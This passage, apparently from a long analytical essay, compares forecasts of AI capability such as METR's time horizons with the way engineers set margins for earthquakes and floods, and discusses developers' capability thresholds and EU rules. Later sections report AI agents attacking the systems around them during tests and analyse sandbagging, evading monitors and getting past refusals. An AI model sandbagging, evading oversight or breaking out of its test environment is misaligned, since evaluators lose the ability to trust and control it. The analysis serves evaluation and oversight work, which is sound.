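| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 970 days | July 2028 |

The choice of start date alone moves the forecast by 17 months. Uncertainty in the starting horizon adds to this. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were at the upper limit of its interval, it would be 1.2 doublings longer, and the dates would come 107 to 236 days earlier. In March 2026, METR also corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is a third of a doubling and makes the dates one to two months later.

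Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, made a similar forecast from METR's later data, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. They found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. On that trend, a model reaches a time horizon of one work-month in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 gives November 2028, outside that range. They calculated the range by resampling the models, so it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of start date or from the tasks.

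A good fit can't settle which start date to use, so the choice has to be based on what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, attributes the recent speed of progress to the growing use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. If that is right, even a trend fitted only to data since 2024 describes a temporary phase.

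By contrast, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports another METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If time horizons began growing faster by the same factor, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69. But the index isn't a time horizon, and the finding covers one company. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also dispute the cause, finding that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

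### Testing the trend on later models

A hindcast shows how the original trend would have performed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. With the doubling time of 207 days from Kwa and colleagues, the forecast for that date is

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

or 3.2 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours is almost four times as long, and even the lower limit of 5 hours is above the forecast.

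This failure is less serious because METR changed the task suite between the forecast and the result, so the two don't come from quite the same measurement. Kwa and colleagues had also reported that the trend might have accelerated, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months in 2024. That rate gives a time horizon of about 7 hours, which is within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who used only the headline figure would have missed this better forecast, but in early 2025 the faster rate was based on very few models.

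Malo and colleagues avoided the change of suite by using Time Horizon 1.1 results throughout. They fitted the trend to leading models released before late February 2025 and compared it with eight later ones. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. A single change in slope could account for all eight, but the error is large and in the unsafe direction for anyone who used the forecast to decide how soon stronger safeguards were needed.

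METR has since measured newer models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take people about a work-week, and that horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

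The GPT-6 Astra result is a useful test of the table from January because METR had published its doubling times before the result existed. A 40-hour horizon is 2.9 doublings from 320 minutes. Extrapolating the fit since 2024 gives a date of August 2026 for that horizon, compared with December 2026 for the fit since 2023 and June 2027 for the fit since 2019. The result is closest to the August 2026 forecast. It is still weak evidence for an exact rate, since "about a work-week" is a second-hand figure and the human times for the long tasks are estimates.

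A work-month is 2.1 doublings from the starting point of 40 hours in September 2026. A model would reach it around April 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or around October 2027 at 196 days per doubling. The range has narrowed from 17 months to six mainly because the extrapolation is shorter. An error in the new starting point would move both dates in the same direction.

### Why a 50% horizon doesn't give a 99% one

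Someone who wants to leave a model to work alone usually needs it to succeed more than half the time. METR also reports 80% horizons, taken from the same fitted curve. According to Malo and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The 50% figure is above METR's reliable range, but the two figures can show how quickly the estimated horizon comes to depend on the curve.

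A logistic curve through both points has b = 0.80. A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, can pass through the same two points. The last column assumes a constant chance of failure per hour of human time and matches only the 50% horizon:

| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
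| 80% | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 20 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 15 minutes |

The 99% success horizon is hundreds of times shorter than the 50% horizon under either of the first two curves, and the two curves' 99% estimates differ by a factor of two. The logistic curve's estimate also falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where the time a task takes humans is a weak predictor of how hard it is for AI.

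METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scorer that rejects every answer, even a perfect model succeeds only 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That would support a forecast of the 99% horizon's growth rate, but not an estimate of its current length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also summarises an analysis by Jonas Moss, who found that allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changes even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

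A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely between them. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third or so, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and the user could recognise a correct answer, seven attempts would give a 99% chance of success. With GPT-5's pattern of results, repeated attempts could solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks. A high success rate therefore depends on knowing which tasks the model can do, which can only partly be predicted from how long they take humans.

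### Whether failure becomes more likely during a task

Some analysts have used the shape of the success curve to infer how failures happen. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human explained METR's data well. In 2026 he and Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 per hour. Overall success is then 52% on one-hour tasks, 42% on two-hour tasks and 34% on four-hour tasks. Treating all tasks as a single process gives an average failure rate of 0.65 per hour in the first hour and 0.11 per hour between the second and the fourth. The rate appears to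 fall, even though it is constant for every task, because the hard tasks fail early and the remaining successes come mostly from easy ones.

Repeated runs can help to separate these explanations. With a constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. This stays true when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The horizon for two successes is then exactly half the ordinary horizon. In Zhao's model, the general formula is

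horizon for two successes = h/2^(1/k)

where k is 1 for a constant failure rate, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one.

Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling rate. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share technical faults. In Time Horizon 1.1, the intervals for three of the five leading models with enough data for that comparison also indicated a rising rate. Nine out of ten did when Zhao compared all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

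This last result is a reason for caution, because the finding may depend on how METR obtained the task lengths. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued for longer. METR's data can't be used to test the second assumption because each task has only one length. A value of k above 1 could mean that mistakes build up during the work, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Zhao, who used AI assistants for much of the derivation and checked the results personally, proposes running the same tasks at several lengths to find out which explanation is right.

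The answer affects how people should use these systems. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, and someone splits the task into two halves that each start afresh. With a constant failure rate, each half succeeds 71% of the time and both succeed 50% of the time, so splitting the task doesn't help. With k = 2, each half succeeds 84% of the time and both succeed 71% of the time.

Evidence from mathematics doesn't settle the question either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) studied 50 computational problems and found moderate support for a constant failure rate after grouping problems of similar length. By Zhao's argument, even a perfect fit would be compatible with a rate that rises within each problem. The strongest systems had 50% horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours on these problems. The leading horizons doubled about every 75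 days, faster than METR's trend, although the human times came from the five quickest solvers of each problem.

### METR's limits and the case for using the trend

METR acknowledges several limits to its time horizons. The people it times have little background on the task, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project would often need less time. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

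Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that these limits are a reason not to use the chart at all. He objects that the sample of people was small and biased, and that the tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

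The best argument for the trend is that a constant proportional error in the horizons doesn't affect the doubling time. If every human time is three times too long for the work of interest, every horizon is also three times too long, but the slope stays the same. The date when the horizon reaches a work-month then moves later by 1.6 doublings, or 141 to 311 days at METR's three rates. METR also examined other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons had very different lengths. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that human time was a poor guide to AI success on video tasks, and that another study found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

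Data from inside AI companies give more reason to doubt the argument. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) estimates 80% horizons for real research work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 660 days at a doubling time of 131 days. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the lag will grow, and no fixed correction to METR's trend will forecast real work. Four months is a short record, and researchers may give newer models harder tasks, so the comparison needs repeating with the same set of tasks each time.

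The November update also reports tests of models on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If every attempt fails, whatever the task's length, the first fit can't estimate a 50% point and the second fit has no trend to extend.

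## How far hazard-model practice applies to AI forecasts

Dam and earthquake engineers set a margin by choosing an acceptable annual probability and designing for the corresponding load. AI developers seldom name a probability. Instead, they define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and test each new model against them.

### Capability thresholds

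OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

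OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. A safety argument needs an upper limit on capability, like the one a balanced rock gives for past earthquake shaking, but completing a task shows only that a model is at least capable enough to do it.

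OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework says the company has added a margin by treating a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

How cautious this rule is depends on how sure OpenAI must be before it rules a threshold out, and OpenAI doesn't specify a confidence level. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 50 on some test, and the score has a standard error of 10 points. A developer who requires 95% confidence can rule the threshold out only if the model scores below 34, and would treat a model with a true score of 30 as over the threshold about 36% of the time. At 80% confidence, the cut-off rises to 42 and false alarms for the same model fall to 12%. A more precise test narrows the margin, so the rule gives developers a reason to improve their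 tests.

The thresholds don't come from a risk calculation. In the 2025 framework, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the 2026 framework, it includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The dollar figures differ at least a hundredfold, but the highest cybersecurity threshold has almost the same wording in both documents. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because one capability might enable both levels of harm. But an engineer who began counting damage a hundred times smaller as severe would normally expect to protect against smaller floods too.

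### The classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the precautionary rule to GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on preliminary test results from the previous few days and expert opinion. On 18 August, it described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

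Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

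These demonstrations are strong evidence that the capability exists. Failed attempts would have been much weaker evidence that Astra lacked it. Later evidence supported the precautionary classification, which came 25 days before the final one, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the rule raises a false alarm.

OpenAI's response was less strict than its 2025 framework had suggested. Under that framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August it paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that eleven days later the company was rewriting the framework, and put the computing overhead of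 the new monitoring at about 20%. By 1 September, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with access to its most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a group of testers. OpenAI had defined the threshold years earlier but not the matching safeguards, so it had to design them while the model was already in use inside the company.

### Buffers in compute and in time

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) between the point where its tests gave warning and the dangerous level. It planned to retest a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A model that only just avoided the warning would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test,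 so it would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level.

This buffer relied on a relation between compute and dangerous capabilities that was based on little data. It also accounted for progress from training better than for progress from other sources, and by 2025 OpenAI was attributing faster releases to reasoning methods that unlock new capabilities without as much training. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It also called for informal forecasts of how results might improve before the next round. Version 3, in force since February 2026, rewrites the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

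The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires both a safety margin and a forecast. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts adherence as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The rules on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to the most advanced models. For each of the main risks, a developer has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin added.

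The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers, but it must state its assumptions. A sample framework from METR (2025) has a section for these estimates.

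The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure comparable to the 95% confidence that nuclear regulators usually require. A developer can work out part of the margin from the time it needs to prepare. Suppose the safeguards for the next tier take six months to build. If the capability doubles every 131 days, as METR's time horizons did from 2023, work has to start when the capability is a factor of 2.6 below the tier. If it doubles every 89 days, the factor is 4.2.

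Under the code, the margin should also reflect the accuracy of similar past assessments, and past errors can be used to set its size. If the next forecast error is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest, it has a 1 in 9 chance of exceeding the largest of eight earlier errors and a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the largest of nineteen. At four forecasts a year, collecting nineteen errors takes almost five years, and by then developers will probably train their models differently.

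### Risk assessment and expert elicitation

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities. A risk analysis under the code follows similar steps. A developer identifies the risks, writes scenarios for each, models how the harm would come about, and estimates its probability and severity.

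Researchers have begun to do this for cyberattacks. In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. Later that year, Steve Barrett and colleagues built nine models of attacks and estimated, for each, how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They collected the estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the other answers and then revise their own. They also used language models as simulated experts. This makes it easy to get more estimates, but the models were trained on what experts have written, so their agreement with the human panel is weak evidence for the panel's estimates.

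Surveying experts doesn't always produce a risk estimate. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it, and 98% considered such audits technically feasible. Even 87% agreement doesn't show how much audits would reduce the risk, which could be by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

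The choice of reviewers also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had an advisory panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, that gave only technical feedback. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first group of assessors. They examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, which gives them access that an outside panel lacks, and they follow protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. In the American procedure for nuclear sites, the review panel must also state whether the experts captured the full range of defensible estimates. An AI risk estimate needs the same check, and assessors whose task is to test safeguards may not provide it.

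### Rates that change within months

A hazard curve is useful for a new building because next decade's earthquakes should be about as frequent as last century's. Flood rates are less stable, but they usually take decades to change. AI capabilities can change within months. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity came out in February 2026, and OpenAI designated Astra Critical in September. By 5 November it had given the same rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, which had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

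A record without accidents is much less reassuring when the accident rate is growing. If the rate is constant, ten years without an event rule out rates above 0.3 a year with 95% confidence. If the rate has doubled every year, it was far below its present level for most of that time, so the same record rules out only a present rate above 2.1 a year. Growth also raises forecasts. The chance of at least one event in the next five years is 5% at a constant rate of 0.01 a year, but 36% if the rate starts at 0.01 and doubles every year.

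Fixed limits also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the limit within a few years.

The rules for assessing models also change. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers with the code and listed safety frameworks for five of them, all in versions no more than about seven months old. A reviewer checking the accuracy of a developer's past assessments may therefore find that no two successive models went through the same procedure.

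Short forecasts and frequent refitting reduce the problem. So does the code's requirement that developers report the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. For example, a developer could commit to repeating the assessment if a new training method raises scores by more than the margin. Such a condition is less necessary in seismic studies, because new evidence about a fault usually arrives slowly.

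### The lack of an upper limit

Engineers could use the strength of the rock at Yucca Mountain to reject the far end of a hazard curve without waiting for an earthquake. No one has established a comparable limit on AI capability. Chips and electricity limit how much compute a developer can use, but the relation between compute and what a model can do has no known ceiling at the levels that matter for safety.

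Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is the highest score the test can record, much as readings on the older magnitude scales stopped rising for the largest earthquakes. A model that could develop far more difficult exploits would get the same score, so a perfect score doesn't establish a ceiling on capability. Adding harder tasks helps, but it makes new scores difficult to compare with old ones, as happened when METR changed its task suite.

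Physical and organisational limits on harm are easier to defend than limits on capability. A model without network access can't attack a hospital directly, however capable it is. A company that admits only 100 vetted customers has limited the number of users. Similarly, the volume of a tank caps the size of a spill even if nobody knows how a leak might start. But these limits apply only while the barriers work. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents compromised another company's systems in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test.

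Refusals are a weaker kind of barrier. Even a high refusal rate is not a bound, because repeated attempts can still get through. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI adds monitoring behind the refusals.

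### Models that respond to being tested

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, whereas measuring a rock doesn't make it harder to topple. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for test results that diverge significantly from performance under real conditions.

Suppose a model can solve half of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises 80% of them as tests and fails those on purpose. It then scores 10%. Adding more tasks would reduce the standard error, to only 0.3 points with 10,000 independent tasks, but the score would still be 40 points too low.

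The 2025 framework offers testers two remedies for sandbagging. They can find a method that brings out the hidden ability, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. If they know that the model recognised at most 80% of the tasks, they can divide the score by 0.2 and recover the 50%. But they have to know that share, and the correction can't raise a score of zero.

OpenAI's tests of Astra raise the same difficulty. After the July incident, OpenAI built tests that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better alignment, which may be correct, but a model that recognised it was being tested would also make no attempts.

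The model's written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors in Astra, might reveal whether it had noticed that it was being tested. For loss of control, however, the second of three tiers in OpenAI's governance framework includes the ability to evade such monitoring and other methods of evaluation, so a test for this tier is least reliable with models that have reached it. Observing models in real use can help, because a model has more difficulty behaving differently in tests when the tests consist of real work. At a July 2026 meeting of the code's signatories, the EU's AI Office discussed using such information alongside pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

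People's responses to a forecast can make it hard to check. If a developer forecasts that a model will enable serious attacks and restricts access to it, the attacks may never happen, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about the model. An earthquake forecast can lead to stronger buildings, but it doesn't affect the shaking, so seismologists can still compare the predicted shaking with what occurs. An AI forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting something the safeguards don't change, such as the unrestricted model's score on a specified test.

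### Where AI forecasters have the advantage

In other ways, AI is easier to study than earthquakes. Seismologists wait decades for a large earthquake close to an instrument, while new leading AI models appear every few months. Suppose a forecaster publishes twenty 80% prediction intervals for the results of future models, and a reviewer rejects the method if twelve or fewer contain the result. If the forecasts are independent, the reviewer has a 3% chance of rejecting a sound method and an 87% chance of rejecting one whose intervals contain only half of the results. At one forecast a quarter, the test would take five years.

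Developers can also make their own data by training a series of small models that differ only in size, and they can fill a gap in the calibration data with one more run. Seismologists cannot set off a comparable series of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 earthquakes on one fault.

AI developers can even train a model to have a fault. The code lists these "model organisms" among its examples of evaluation methods. A developer might train 40 models to hide an ability, then ask testers to find them in a larger group without knowing which models have the fault. If the testers find 36, their true detection rate is probably between 76% and 97%. Geologists have no check this direct on the methods they use to date balanced rocks. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so the result is more likely to overstate the detection rate than to understate it.

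These advantages mostly concern capability and common behaviour. Three years of accurate test-score predictions give little evidence about whether a catastrophe has an annual probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Hazard analysts can't check such predictions quickly either, but they can use smaller, more frequent earthquakes and floods from the same source to estimate the rate of large ones.

### Whether to put numbers on the risk

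Some people object that numerical estimates of AI risk are falsely precise. Suppose analysts estimate that 200 groups would use a model for serious cyberattacks, each would make two attempts a year, the safeguards would miss 5% of the attempts, and 2% of the missed attempts would succeed. The product is 0.4 successful attacks a year. There is little data for any of the four inputs. If the 90% range for each one extends a factor of three either way and the errors are independent, the range for the product is 0.04 to 3.6. If all the errors go in the same direction because the analysts share a mistaken assumption, the range is 0.005 to 32.

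A developer who quotes only the 0.4 could use it to justify a release that the range doesn't support. The calculation also leaves out every route to harm the analysts did not list. An assessment limited to malicious users would have assigned no risk to the July incident, which needed no malicious user.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a judgement in words depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. A committee that calls this risk "moderate" must also make assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often the safeguards fail. If two members agree on the word but their estimates of the number of attackers differ tenfold, they may never find out. Writing down the estimates would reveal the disagreement, and a later count of blocked attempts could show whose estimate was closer.

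Under the code, developers must estimate both probability and severity, but they can express the result as a word, a cell in a matrix or numbers. A matrix with numerical ranges can look more exact than it is. Suppose one cell covers probabilities of 1% to 10% and damage of €1 million to €100 million. An event with a 1.1% probability and €1.1 million in damage has an expected cost of about €12,000. An event with a 9.9% probability and €99 million in damage falls in the same cell, but its expected cost is €9.8 million, about 800 times as much.

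The case for numbers is stronger when analysts use them to compare options. In the cyberattack example, halving the share of attempts that the safeguards miss halves the number of successful attacks, whether there are 20 groups or 2,000. The developer can compare that improvement with a safeguard that reduces attempts by a quarter, without knowing the total. A rule that permits release below a fixed probability requires an estimate of the total, and for AI the inputs are seldom good enough to show which side of the limit it falls on. A developer who prefers words can still state the range of probabilities that each word covers, so that a reviewer can compare the forecast with what happens.
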